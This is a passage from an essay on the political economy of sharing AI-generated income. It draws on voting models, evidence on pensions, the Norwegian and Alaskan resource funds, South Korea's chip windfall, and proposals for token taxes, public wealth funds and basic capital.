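The maker of the twelfth good, a relative luxury, wants the tax because it would otherwise have no customers. The maker of the fifth good already sells to everyone, so the tax only costs it money. If one owner decides policy, a luxury producer will choose a basic income just large enough for people to afford its product, and a producer of necessities will choose none. If the government can't collect enough tax to pay for the basic income, the luxury producer may prefer to restrict AI so that skilled workers keep their wages.

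Saint-Paul also considers what happens if owners compete by offering money to politicians. Then the policy that makes the owners richest as a group wins, because they can pay the most for it. In the example, the owners keep 5 without the tax and 4 with it, so there is no redistribution.

The owners lose as a group because they are paying for their own sales. They give each worker 2, and the worker spends it on goods that cost 1 to make. The owners get their 2 back but have spent 1 on materials and labour. The luxury producer gains only because other owners provide most of the money that workers spend.

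Workers in this model still earn an unskilled wage. If AI eliminated that wage too, the makers of necessities would also lose their customers, and more owners would want someone else to pay for a basic income. But owners as a group would still do better to use their machines to make things for themselves or one another than to give the products away. The need for customers could lead some companies to support redistribution, especially those that sell to middle-income people, but it gives owners as a group no reason to pay for it.

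Saint-Paul's result changes if the public can force the owners to accept some redistribution. Makers of necessities would then have to share the gains from AI, and they would try to block the technology if they expected the tax to be high enough.

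## Whether votes alone can keep redistribution going

The owners of AI may have no reason of their own to share its profits, but voters, including people who lose their jobs, could elect a government that makes the owners share. Premise 4 is that elections, courts and legal rights won't sustain redistribution once governments no longer need people. By contrast, the best-known economic model of voting predicts that redistribution will grow if AI makes a few people much richer than everyone else.

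### What a majority would vote for

Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, assume that a government taxes everyone's income at the same rate and pays the money back in equal amounts. People with less than the mean income gain from this, and people with more lose. A few very high incomes pull the mean above the median, the income of the person in the middle, so a majority gains from some redistribution. Voters stop short of taxing everything because they know high taxes make people work less.

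Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2013), in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, give a simpler version in which taxes waste some of the economy's income. Suppose a tax rate of t wastes t²/2 of mean income. If ȳ is the mean, someone with an income of y lives on

(1 − t)y + tȳ − (t²/2)ȳ.

Raising the tax rate slightly costs this person y and returns ȳ(1 − t) per unit of increase. This person prefers the rate at which these are equal, t = 1 − y/ȳ. The median voter's preferred rate wins the election, because everyone richer would vote against a higher rate and everyone poorer would vote against a lower one.

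| | Before automation | AI enriches a few | The median voter also loses all income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean income | 40,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Median income | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Median divided by mean | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tax rate the median voter prefers | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Payment to each person | 8,750 | 56,250 | 60,000 |
| Median voter lives on | 31,250 | 63,750 | 60,000 |

In the last column, a median voter without a job lives almost twice as well as before automation. That result depends on growth, because the same voter would get only 20,000 if mean income had stayed at 40,000. The 100% rate comes from the simple formula, whereas in Meltzer and Richard's own model the rate always stays below 100%.

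The median voter's preferred tax rate also depends on how much income is wasted when the government taxes it. Meltzer and Richard's model has no capital, so owners can't move profits abroad. If they could, and this doubled the waste to t², the median voter in the middle column would prefer a rate of 37.5% instead of 75%.

The median voter in a more unequal society can want less redistribution. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two societies, each with three equally large groups. In one, the groups have incomes of 2, 3 and 7. The mean is 4 and the median is 3, so the median voter wants a tax of 25%. In the other, the incomes are 0, 4 and 8. This society is more unequal, but its median income equals the mean, so its median voter wants no tax.

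Early automation could look like the second society. If AI took the jobs of a tenth of workers and raised the pay of most others, the median voter might have no personal reason to support higher taxes. The model predicts a large increase in redistribution only once the median voter's income falls far below the average.

### How cheap redistribution could become

Redistribution could also survive if economic growth makes it cheap. Suppose output per head is 100 and the government pays everyone 50, which takes half of output. If output per head grows tenfold, to 1,000, the same payment takes 5%. Voters would then need little influence to preserve the payment, since the owners of AI would keep most of the other 95% and might not think the payment worth opposing.

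Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* reports that some economists expect growth of 20 to 30% a year if AI can do every human task. Output would then grow tenfold in about nine to thirteen years, compared with 78 years at 3% growth.

Even with growth, the argument could fail because land is scarce. Suppose rent takes 15 of the payment of 50. If the rich compete for land and rents rise tenfold along with output, renting the same home will cost 150, three times the payment. The government could build more homes, tax land or raise the payment in line with output. But a payment that rises with output always costs 50% of it, however much the economy grows.

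People in charge may also refuse to pay for transfers they could easily afford, as foreign aid shows. Rich countries give only about 0.3% of their national income in aid, although a little more would greatly improve the lives of very poor people. Those people can't vote in the donor countries and don't work or pay taxes there, so the example doesn't show which kind of leverage matters.

A defender of Kulveit and colleagues' paper raised a similar worry in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argued that owners and states could easily afford to keep humanity alive but would probably prefer to use the resources for something else, such as running AI systems that imitate the best of humanity. Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay, replied that supporting everyone alive today, with each person allowed up to eight children, might be even cheaper than the commenter realised. Few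 owners are likely to want to replace people with imitations, but a more ordinary desire, such as wanting more computing power, could have the same effect if voters couldn't stop them.

### What democracies have done

The voting model predicts that countries that become democracies will tax more and become more equal. Acemoglu and colleagues followed 184 countries from 1960 to 2010 and found that democracy reliably raised taxes but had no consistent effect on inequality. In the long run, it raised tax revenue as a share of GDP by about 16%, which would take a country from 20% of GDP to about 23%. Secondary school enrolment also rose.

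Acemoglu and colleagues don't claim that these correlations isolate the effect of democracy. They also warn that poor data on inequality may have hidden a real effect. But research on existing democracies also gives the model little support. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* tested it on American states between 1979 and 1991 and found little evidence that more unequal states redistributed more. Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017), in *Inequality and the Size of Government*, note that studies often reject the prediction, though some comparisons between countries support it.

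One explanation is that middle-class voters choose benefits for themselves. A government can spend the new revenue on universities or pensions linked to past earnings, and the poor may get very little. During a transition to AI, voters who still had jobs might prefer subsidies for their own retraining to an income for people who had already lost their jobs.

Another is that the rich pay to control politics after everyone gets the vote. They can fund parties, lobby or own the media, and in Acemoglu and colleagues' model they do so whenever it costs less than the taxes they would otherwise pay. In the table above, someone with ten times the mean income loses about 91,000 a year to redistribution before automation and about 844,000 afterwards. Automation therefore gives this person a reason to spend about nine times as much on preventing redistribution, even as it gives the median voter a reason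 to triple the tax rate. AI companies and their backers already spend heavily on campaigns, though so far mostly to influence regulation.

Evidence from land ownership fits this explanation. Inequality tended to rise after democratisation where a few people owned most of the land. Acemoglu and colleagues interpret this as landowners partly controlling the new democracy. Ownership of AI could be more concentrated than ownership of land ever was. But most of these countries were new democracies, and landlords could often tell their tenants how to vote, whereas an AI company has no such power over people who don't work for it.

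Voters may also care about other things more than money. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a model by John Roemer in which a poor Catholic votes for a party because it shares his religion, even though it opposes redistribution. In Meltzer and Richard's model, voters choose only a tax rate, but real voters choose between parties that also disagree about immigration, crime and abortion.

### Whose wishes become policy

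Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known evidence that American policy follows the wishes of the rich. They took 1,779 survey questions asked between 1981 and 2002 about proposed policy changes and checked whether each change happened within four years. They used people at the 50th percentile of income to represent average citizens and those at the 90th to represent the economic elite. Each group's wishes predicted policy when analyzed separately. When Gilens and Page put both groups in the same equation, along with interest groups, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the coefficient for the elite fell only from 0.81 to 0.76.

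Bashir (2015) argues that this method can't reliably separate the influence of average citizens from that of the elite because the two groups mostly want the same things. In his simulated data, average citizens had about half as much influence as the elite, yet the method estimated their influence as essentially zero in more than 20% of trials. In the real data, average citizens got what they wanted about as often as the elite did when the two disagreed. Changes happened 47% of the time when at least 80% of median earners wanted them, and 52% of the time when at least 80% of the elite did.

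Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, accepts that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want, but argues that this is because richer people happen to want the same policies. Bashir's figures make it much less certain that average citizens have no influence of their own, though the figures don't refute Gilens's explanation.

AI could make this dispute much more important. The two groups may agree so often today because most people in both work for a living, pay income tax and hope to retire. If the median voter lived on a state payment and richer people lived on shares in AI companies, they would disagree about the size of that payment whenever the government set a budget, and if Gilens is right, the median voter would usually lose.

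However, someone at the 90th income percentile is more likely to be an engineer or a manager than a billionaire. AI might take that person's job too, which would give the median voter an influential ally. Gilens and Page have almost no data on the much smaller group that might own most of the AI.

Policy is also hard to change in general, as only a third of the proposed changes in the data happened. This protects existing pensions and schools, because abolishing them also requires a policy change, but it makes a new tax on AI profits or a basic income harder to introduce, even with a large majority in favour. If wage tax revenue disappeared and the legislature did nothing, the old benefits would remain in law while the money for them ran out.

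### Why pensioners do so well

Pensioners are the hardest case for the theory that governments support people because they need their work and taxes. Most pensioners no longer work, yet the average OECD country spends about 8% of GDP on public pensions, and many pensioners also receive expensive health care. If they get this support because they vote, a population without jobs could expect similar treatment.

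About three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over reported voting in 2024, compared with just under half of those aged 18 to 24, according to the Census Bureau. In Meltzer and Richard's model, having more pensioners affects policy in the same way as giving more poor people the vote, because both groups favour wage taxes that they don't pay themselves.

But pensioners are a minority, so they can't outvote everyone else. Dictatorships pay pensions too. Gil, Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin, cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, compared democracies with other countries and found no relationship between democracy and any policy they studied, including public pensions. Votes may make pensions more generous in some countries, but governments evidently have other reasons to pay them.

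Past contributions may be one of these reasons. Franklin Roosevelt wanted workers to pay into Social Security, the American public pension, so that "no damn politician" could scrap it. In 2026 the average retired worker receives about $2,070 a month. An older American who never paid in can get at most $994 a month from the main federal programme for poor pensioners, and only if she has hardly any savings. Both groups can vote, so the difference suggests contributions matter, although people who depend on the smaller programme are also fewer and poorer.

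State pensions don't have to depend on contributions, though. New Zealand pays the same basic pension to nearly everyone over 65 who has lived there long enough, whatever they earned or paid in tax. Contributions also give people little legal protection. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right to their Social Security benefits, so Congress may cut them.

The effect of working relatives is harder to test because pensioners have them in almost every country. A worker whose parents lost their pension might have to support them herself, and she expects to need a pension too. The people who fund pensions therefore have a personal reason to keep them. That reason would disappear if nobody worked, because the owners paying for everyone's income would never expect to need it themselves.

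New Zealand's pension is the most encouraging example for a world without work, because people qualify by living in the country, whether or not they have worked. But workers still pay for it, and they expect to receive it later. No country has tested whether a majority of voters can keep a pension when the people who fund it will never need one.

Pensioners may also be poor allies for people who lose their jobs to AI. Meltzer and Richard point out that a pensioner with a lot of property will support taxes on wages but oppose taxes on property. Many pensioners own a home or have savings in shares. If governments had to replace wage taxes with taxes on capital, these pensioners, who are among the most reliable voters, would have a reason to vote against the change.

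### What voters say about AI

In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 64% of US adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

Few American voters treat AI as a political priority. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, reviewed the polling in May 2026 in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. As of January, AI was rising in importance faster than any other issue, but it was still not among voters' top 20. When Fox News asked Americans in April to name the most important issue in their own words, at most 1% named AI. Hall found no state or federal bill designed for mass unemployment. Most state bills about AI and work dealt with narrower problems, such as employers using AI to monitor staff.

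People who support redistribution in general may still vote against a particular tax. Large majorities in both parties favour regulating AI when pollsters ask broad questions, but on more specific questions Democrats want much more economic intervention than Republicans. Hall expects the gap to widen when politicians start arguing over actual proposals. In 2020, well before most people had heard of chatbots, Pew found that 54% of Americans opposed a basic income of $1,000 a month and 45% supported it.

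People would probably answer differently after losing a job. Hall predicts a serious backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public blames AI. He admits the figure is arbitrary, but it draws on estimates that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point, and a two-point swing would have been enough to change the result in 2024. Those estimates come mostly from recessions, when output falls too, so they may not apply to an economy that is growing quickly while people lose their jobs.

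The backlash could spread far beyond the people who lose their jobs. Hall cites research showing that voters judge the economy partly by what happens to their neighbours and to people like them. A plumber whose daughter can't find an office job may vote against the government even though he is busier than ever. This makes voting more powerful during early automation than the median-voter model suggests.

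However, angry voters might not ask for redistribution. Hall expects demands for very high taxes, but also for bans on AI in some industries or a requirement that workers consent before a company automates their jobs. A ban could preserve people's wages, and therefore their leverage, but it would leave less AI income to share.

Hall doubts that AI companies can settle the matter in advance by offering shorter working weeks or public investment funds. He argues that major social reforms come from the people who need them, citing the New Deal and Britain's post-war welfare state. But sit-down strikes helped bring about the New Deal, and Hall credits the British reforms partly to mass labour organisation and mobilisation for war. Voters won these reforms while governments also needed them as workers and soldiers, so the examples offer little evidence about what votes alone could achieve.

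### Whether people would respond in time

Davidson is more optimistic because the changes described in *Gradual Disempowerment* would happen slowly. People would see the problem developing, understand it much better than they do now, and be able to ask AI systems for help. He contrasts this with a coup or an AI takeover, where it may be too late to act by the time anyone notices. If pensions started to shrink, voters could elect someone who promised to restore them.

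He also objects to the paper's economic argument. If AI systems earn no wages, he argues, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, people could tax that income at more than 50% and keep the proceeds. He therefore sees no reason for humanity as a whole to become poor. He thinks everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than a few people seizing extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

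Davidson disputes the claim that all people would lose power, but he concedes most of the points that matter for redistribution. He agrees that states lose a reason to look after citizens whose work has no economic value, and that power could end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. This could happen without a plot, because the elite would only have to let markets and competition take their course.

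In the comments, Davidson suggested that many people would own capital and so wouldn't depend on the government's payments. A defender of the paper answered that someone who can still earn a wage can survive losing their savings, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If nobody could earn a wage, everyone would be in the pensioner's position, so a single broken promise could do much more harm. Most people also own little capital, and the commenter pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Davidson accepted that such restrictions would favour the people allowed to invest.

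His argument about time applies best to changes that voters can see and reverse. A pension cut is easy to see, but it is harder to notice that a tax office has come to depend on a company's software, or that owners have moved their profits to another country. A response through elections also requires that elections still work when voters decide to act.

### Whether elections would keep their force

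A vote is valuable partly because it commits a government to future redistribution after the threat of revolt has passed, but that commitment depends on later elections. *AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024) describes a feedback loop that could undermine it. As inequality grows, rich people gain more influence over policy and other people become more discontented. Democracy then becomes less able to reduce inequality, which continues to grow. A sudden loss of jobs could speed this up and leave the country stuck with larger income gaps and a weaker voice for ordinary citizens.

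Daron Acemoglu, an economist who did much of the research on democracy and redistribution, gave a similar warning in February 2026. He said that US democracy "is not going to survive" if the country keeps destroying jobs and increasing inequality (Angelo, 2026, *The Nobel laureate who cowrote ‘Why Nations Fail’ warns U.S. democracy won’t survive*). He sees President Trump as a symptom of a decline that began years earlier. In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, replied that new technology has always destroyed some jobs and created better ones.

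Acemoglu thinks the job losses have already begun, but the figures in the article are weak evidence of this. American companies announced 1.2 million layoffs in 2025 and attributed just over 50,000 of them, about 4%, to AI. His warning is about what would happen if the losses became much larger.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether mass unemployment destroys democracies. Dorrell notes that just over 30% of German workers were unemployed in 1933, when Hitler took power. He also mentions Greece, Spain and Portugal, where trust in political institutions fell during the eurozone crisis. But Greece and Spain kept holding free elections even though unemployment passed 25% in both countries. Voters there punished the governing parties and elected new ones to parliament, but they couldn't prevent large cuts to public spending, because their governments depended on foreign lenders.

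All these governments also relied on people to staff their offices, courts and armies, so the survival of elections in Greece and Spain is weak evidence about how a government would act if it could ignore an election result without those people's cooperation.

### Changing what voters want

Elections might not protect redistribution if the people in power could cheaply change what voters want. Meltzer and Richard assume that voters understand taxes perfectly and know their own interests. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) instead models an elite that needs majority support for each policy and can pay to shift public opinion. Small shifts are cheap, but the cost rises steeply as the elite tries to persuade more people at once.

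Suppose 70% of voters support generous pensions. The elite is content with this today, but there is a 50% chance that it will want to cut them next year. Moving opinion by 10 percentage points costs 1 unit, and moving it by 20 points at once costs 4 units. If voters are evenly split, the elite can choose either policy.

| | Cost this year | Cost next year, if it wants the cut | Average total cost |
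|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then move opinion from 70% to 50% | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Move to 60% now, then to 50% if needed | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Kunievsky finds that a single elite will always either leave public opinion alone or push it towards an even split, because a divided public is cheaper to steer. The elite therefore saves money by weakening support for pensions before it knows whether it wants to cut them. If AI makes persuasion cheaper, the public will become divided sooner.

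Two rival elites may behave differently from a single one. A party that leaves the public evenly split makes it easy for its opponents to win people back when they take power. It may therefore try to build a majority for its policy so large that opponents would find it too expensive to reverse. A party that supported pensions could use the same persuasion technology to protect them, so cheaper persuasion doesn't necessarily harm redistribution. Much would depend on whether both sides could afford the technology.

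Kunievsky assumes that paying for persuasion works and models only how an elite would use it. The model also treats people as passive, though they talk to each other and know from experience whether they can pay the rent. It should be easier to persuade someone that a distant tax reform is harmless than that her income hasn't fallen. The greater danger for redistribution may therefore be in technical decisions, such as whether to tax AI licence fees or how to adjust a benefit for inflation, which can matter a great deal over twenty years without changing anyone's income much in the first year.

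## Arrangements that could keep redistribution working

People who expect to lose leverage can try to secure a share of AI's income while they still have that leverage. Any arrangement would have to raise enough money, give those in power a reason to keep paying, and be hard to cancel. Most proposals deal mainly with raising the money. Norway and Alaska, which tried to turn oil into a lasting income for their people, provide better evidence on the other two conditions.

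### Norway's oil fund

Norway had been a democracy for generations when it found oil. Parliament took control of the government in 1884, and by 1913 all adult men and women could vote. Its officials also had experience bargaining over natural resources. Under laws from the early twentieth century, private companies could build hydroelectric plants only if they agreed to give the plants to the state several decades later. National insurance for pensions, sickness and disability began in 1967, two years before Phillips Petroleum found Ekofisk, the country's first big oil field.

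Norway's parliament created a fund for the oil revenue in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. The money comes from a 78% tax on oil profits and from the state's stakes in the oil fields. The central bank invests all of it abroad, so ministers can't use it to rescue a favoured local company. Since 2001 governments have followed a rule to spend, on average, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. They first estimated that return at 4% of the fund's value a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017.

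Norway's oil fund holds about $2.1 trillion and now puts more money into the budget than oil profits do, according to The Fulcrum. The fund is worth about $375,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people. Withdrawing 3% a year gives the government about $63 billion, or $11,000 per person, which covers roughly a quarter of its spending. The money joins ordinary tax revenue to pay for hospitals, schools and pensions, and the fund sends no cheques to individuals.

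The spending rule isn't in the constitution, so a simple majority in parliament could drop it. It has lasted because the main parties agree on it, but it has also been easy to keep. The fund has grown so fast that 3% of it has bought more almost every year, and no Norwegian government has yet had to follow the rule through a long decline in the fund's value.

Norway's governments also kept taxing people. VAT is 25%, the top rate on salaries is about 47%, and most adults have a job. Norwegians therefore still have whatever influence comes from working and paying taxes, and the government has never had to decide whether to share the fund with people whose work and taxes it didn't need.

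### Alaska's dividend

In 1969 Alaska auctioned drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay for $900 million, several times its annual budget, and spent the money within a few years. Many residents thought the state had wasted it. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil and mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. The amendment lets the legislature invest this money but not spend it, and leaves the legislature to decide how to use the fund's earnings.

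In 1980 Alaska's legislature repealed the state income tax and created a yearly dividend from the state's Permanent Fund. The first version paid more to long-standing residents, until the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982. Alaska then paid everyone $1,000. Starting the next year, a formula in state law set the total dividend at about half of the fund's average yearly earnings over five years, divided equally among residents, including children.

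Governments followed the formula for more than three decades. When oil was cheap in 1999, legislators asked voters whether the state could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and 83% said no. Then the price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in 2014 to below $30 in early 2016. The state had no income tax or sales tax to replace the lost revenue, and its deficit passed $3 billion. Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the money for the dividend, which would otherwise have been about $2,050.

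A state senator and two former senators sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the formula didn't bind the legislature or the governor. With few exceptions, the state constitution forbids dedicating revenue to a purpose in advance. The 1976 amendment made an exception for putting money into the fund, but not for paying out what the fund earned. The dividend therefore needs the legislature's approval every year, and the governor can veto it.

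| Year | Dividend per person |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 |
| 2017 | $1,100 |
| 2018 | $1,600 |
| 2019 | $1,606 |
| 2020 | $992 |
| 2021 | $1,114 |
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |

Alaska's large Permanent Fund dividend in 2022 came when oil was expensive and the governor and most legislators were up for election. The dividend formula is still law, and in 2025 it would have paid each resident more than $3,500 if legislators had followed it. But since 2018 another law has let the state withdraw about 5% of the fund's value each year, and legislators decide how to split that between dividends and public services.

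Cutting the dividend hurt poor families most. A family of four lost about $4,000 in 2016 whether it earned $30,000 or $300,000, while an income tax would have raised most of the money from the richer family. The state House passed an income tax in 2017, but the Senate rejected it. Voters then elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full dividend, but the legislature refused to pay it. No government has abolished the dividend, though, and the constitutional protection of the fund itself has held for half a century.

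Norway has kept to a rule with no legal force, while Alaska broke a formula in its own law. Their other sources of revenue probably mattered more than the legal form of the rules. Norway had kept its ordinary taxes, but Alaska had repealed its income tax, so when oil revenue fell, the dividend was the largest sum the state could draw on. A country that let its other taxes shrink and relied on AI revenue would be in Alaska's position.

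### South Korea's chip windfall

South Korea already has a windfall from AI, because Samsung and SK hynix make memory chips for data centres. Financial firms expect the two companies to pay more than 100 trillion won in corporate tax in 2027, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Presidential office floats nationwide AI dividend* (2026). All South Korean companies together paid 84.6 trillion won in 2025.

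In May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, then the South Korean president's policy chief, proposed returning part of the windfall from the chip industry to the public as a "citizen dividend". He argued that the industry rests on half a century of national investment, and pointed to Norway's fund as an example. Some critics called the proposal socialism. El Financiero's *¿Corea del Sur creará su ‘Pensión del Bienestar?* (2026) reports that the main share index lost more than $300 billion in value in about 90 minutes, then recovered. Kim explained that he wanted to spend the extra revenue from existing taxes, not impose a new one, and the president's office called the idea his personal view.

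Business and unions disagreed about how much claim the state should have on company profits (Jung, 2026, *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?*). In July the government and the ruling party planned a fund to invest the tax windfall from the chip boom (Yi, 2026, *Government eyes new fund to invest tax windfall from AI-driven chip boom*). President Lee Jae Myung then announced a "future response fund" for new industries and for policies to help younger people (The Korea Times, 2026, *Lee says will create 'future response' fund using extra tax revenue*).

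The idea of a dividend returned on 30 November, when Kim Min-seok, the leader of the ruling party, suggested a "K-bonus". In The Korea Times' *DPK leader floats distributing 'public dividends' using excess tax revenue* (2026), he cites a Bank of Korea estimate that the chip boom would generate 576 trillion won of excess value this year, with 328 trillion going to businesses and 41 trillion to households. He did not name an amount for the bonus, but if the government paid out 10 trillion won, each South Korean would get about 193,000 won ($145).

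A bonus like this is easy to start because it needs no new tax, but it lasts only as long as there is a surplus and the government is willing to share it. South Korea's politicians are debating it while they still depend on workers and voters as much as ever, so we can't infer from their interest in sharing what they would do later. The fall in share prices is weak evidence that investors could block a dividend, since the market had risen by more than 80% that year and investors were nervous about any bad news.

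### Taxing the use of AI

AI companies often charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Irwin and colleagues propose adding a tax to these bills. The AI company would pay it to the government of the customer's country, wherever the servers were, so a 10% tax on a $1 bill would raise 10 cents. They want governments to pass the tax soon, because they expect states that depend on AI revenue to lose their reason to look after citizens.

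But a token tax is itself AI revenue, so a government that no longer cared about its citizens could keep collecting it and spend the money on something else. Passing the tax early helps citizens only if the law also commits the money to them. A defender could reply that people who already receive a payment will fight to keep it. Alaska's dividend is evidence for both sides, since it has survived but pays much less than the amount set in law.

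The tax might also raise little, because Irwin and colleagues would charge it only on final consumers. If Americans spent $100 billion a year on AI and consumers accounted for $30 billion of it, a 10% tax would raise $3 billion, or about $9 per person. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, also recommend exempting businesses, because taxes on every step of production would add up in the final price. But under this exemption, a law firm that replaced twenty lawyers with AI would owe nothing, while a student with a chatbot subscription would pay. This fits badly with another of Irwin and colleagues' aims, to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers.

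Collecting the tax would be difficult too. A company could report fewer tokens than it sold, so Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to keep independent counts. If the counts were unreliable, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, as Norway does with oil prices. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't made the first two methods work. A business running a free model on its own chips would escape all three unless governments kept a register of advanced chips.

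Even a well-run token tax may matter less over time. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare proposals using a simple model in which production needs physical capital and thinking, and either people or AI can do the thinking. In this model, companies can copy AI software onto any available chip, so software becomes abundant while chips and robots become scarce. Their owners end up with nearly all the income, leaving almost no software income to tax.

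The table gives their long-run results. In every row except the last, the government divides the revenue equally among everyone.

| Policy | Long-run effect on income inequality |
|---|---|
| Tax on capital, including chips and robots | Lower |
| Sale of permits to build chips and robots | Lower |
| Tax on energy or land | Somewhat lower, less certain |
| Tax on consumption | Somewhat lower, less certain |
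| Tax on AI software or tokens | No change |
| Capital given to everyone | Lower |

In the short run, Growiec and colleagues think a token tax could reduce inequality more than a capital tax, because a few companies own most of the AI. Their long-run result is probably too pessimistic about the tax that Irwin and colleagues propose. A customer's bill for tokens also covers the cost of the chips that the AI runs on, so a percentage of the bill would capture some of the income from chips. Growiec and colleagues also assume that the government collects the tax and pays out the money.

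### Public funds that own AI companies

A government that owns shares in an AI company receives part of the company's profits without a new tax. Korinek and Lockwood describe this as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but the government keeps most of its wage tax revenue. If AI takes over most work, the shares should gain value as that revenue disappears.

OpenAI proposed such a fund on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). In the main passage, quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, a Public Wealth Fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies there to work out where the fund's first assets would come from. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence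 Age* (2026), on OpenAI's website, calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By 9 June OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to fund.

In July the Financial Times reported a more specific plan from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The largest AI developers would each give 5% of their shares to a fund like Alaska's. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'dan ABD hükümetine yüzde 5 hisse teklifi* adds that OpenAI had discussed public ownership with President Trump and two cabinet members, that Congress might have to approve a deal, and that it was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would join. Altman also spoke to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares.

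These plans would raise very different amounts. Suppose five AI companies are worth $1 trillion each and their shares earn 4% a year.

| Share the public owns | Value per American | Income per American each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $735 | $29 |
| 50% | $7,350 | $294 |
| 100% | $14,700 | $588 |

At these values, even complete ownership would provide far less than a wage. The companies would have to become about 34 times as valuable before a half share paid each person $10,000 a year. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that 5% is either based on hype or far too little to cover the damage, and these figures support the second point. Altman once suggested instead that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. If they issued new shares to do this, the public would own 22% of each company after ten years and about half after 28.

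A government that owns AI shares also has a reason to protect the companies' profits, for example by tolerating a monopoly. Taxes create the same conflict, since a government that takes 25% of a company's profit already gains when the profit grows. A government that owns shares can reduce the conflict by having an independent manager run the shareholding, as Norway does. Futurism objects that the fund would tie people's welfare to the tech industry's booms and busts. The fund could spread its money across many industries, as OpenAI suggests, though it would then gain less if AI companies took most of the income.

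A public fund can be easy to raid because its money is all in one place. Ireland started saving for future pensions in 2001 and spent most of the fund, more than €20 billion, on rescuing its banks after the financial crisis. Alaska's constitution protects its fund better, but the legislature still controls the earnings.

Companies can break promises too. *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) treats OpenAI's document as self-promotion before the company sells shares to the public. The company's history is a better reason for caution. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in and said anything above the cap would go to its nonprofit. In 2025 it removed the cap and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company instead. A company could change a voluntary pledge to share future profits in the same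 way unless the pledge became a contract the public could enforce.

Governments could instead ask for shares when companies need something from them. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies receiving large public grants, computing power or contracts give 1 to 5% of their equity to a public fund. This would raise less than Sanders's tax, but companies would have a reason to agree.

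### Giving people shares of their own

If each person owned the shares directly, the government wouldn't have to approve a payment every year. Economists call this arrangement universal basic capital. Growiec and colleagues see one advantage in it over taxing capital to pay a basic income. They expect owners of capital to respond to a tax by hiding profits and lobbying for payments that grow more slowly than the economy. People who own capital themselves receive more whenever it earns more, without a new law.

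Some governments have tried giving children small amounts of capital. Britain opened a Child Trust Fund for every child born between September 2002 and the start of 2011, and put at least £250 into each until August 2010. A new government then cut the grants and soon ended them to save money, but children kept the accounts they already had. Under a 2025 law, the US government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At 5% a year after inflation, the $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 by the time the child turned 18.

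A capital grant large enough to live on would cost far more. At a return of 4%, a person needs $500,000 to receive $20,000 a year. Giving that much to every American would cost $170 trillion, nearly all the wealth American households own today. The government could afford this only if AI made capital much more valuable. It would have to obtain the shares before that happened or take them from their owners afterwards.

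People can also sell what they own. Russia gave each citizen a privatisation voucher in 1992, and many sold theirs for very little, which helped a few buyers gain control of large companies. Growiec and colleagues conclude that universal capital reduces inequality only if people can't sell it or accumulate other people's holdings. In 1971, the United States settled Alaska Natives' land claims partly by giving them shares in new companies. It barred them from selling the shares for 20 years, and Congress later extended the ban until a company's shareholders vote to lift it.

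A ban on selling shares protects poor owners from a bad bargain, but it also removes some of their leverage. Unlike the merchant who shipped his stock abroad, they can't move their shares out of the government's reach.

Governments can also tax or seize individual holdings. In 2008 Argentina took over private pension accounts worth about $30 billion. Two years later Hungary pressed about three million people to return their private pension savings to the state, and almost all of them did. Both countries were democracies that needed their workers. Ordinary shares are harder to take from small owners, because doing so would frighten the large investors who hold the same kind of shares. This protects small owners only if the law treats their shares and those of large investors alike. Argentina and Hungary could single out pension accounts because those accounts were a separate legal category,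 as special shares for citizens would be.

### A legal right to an income

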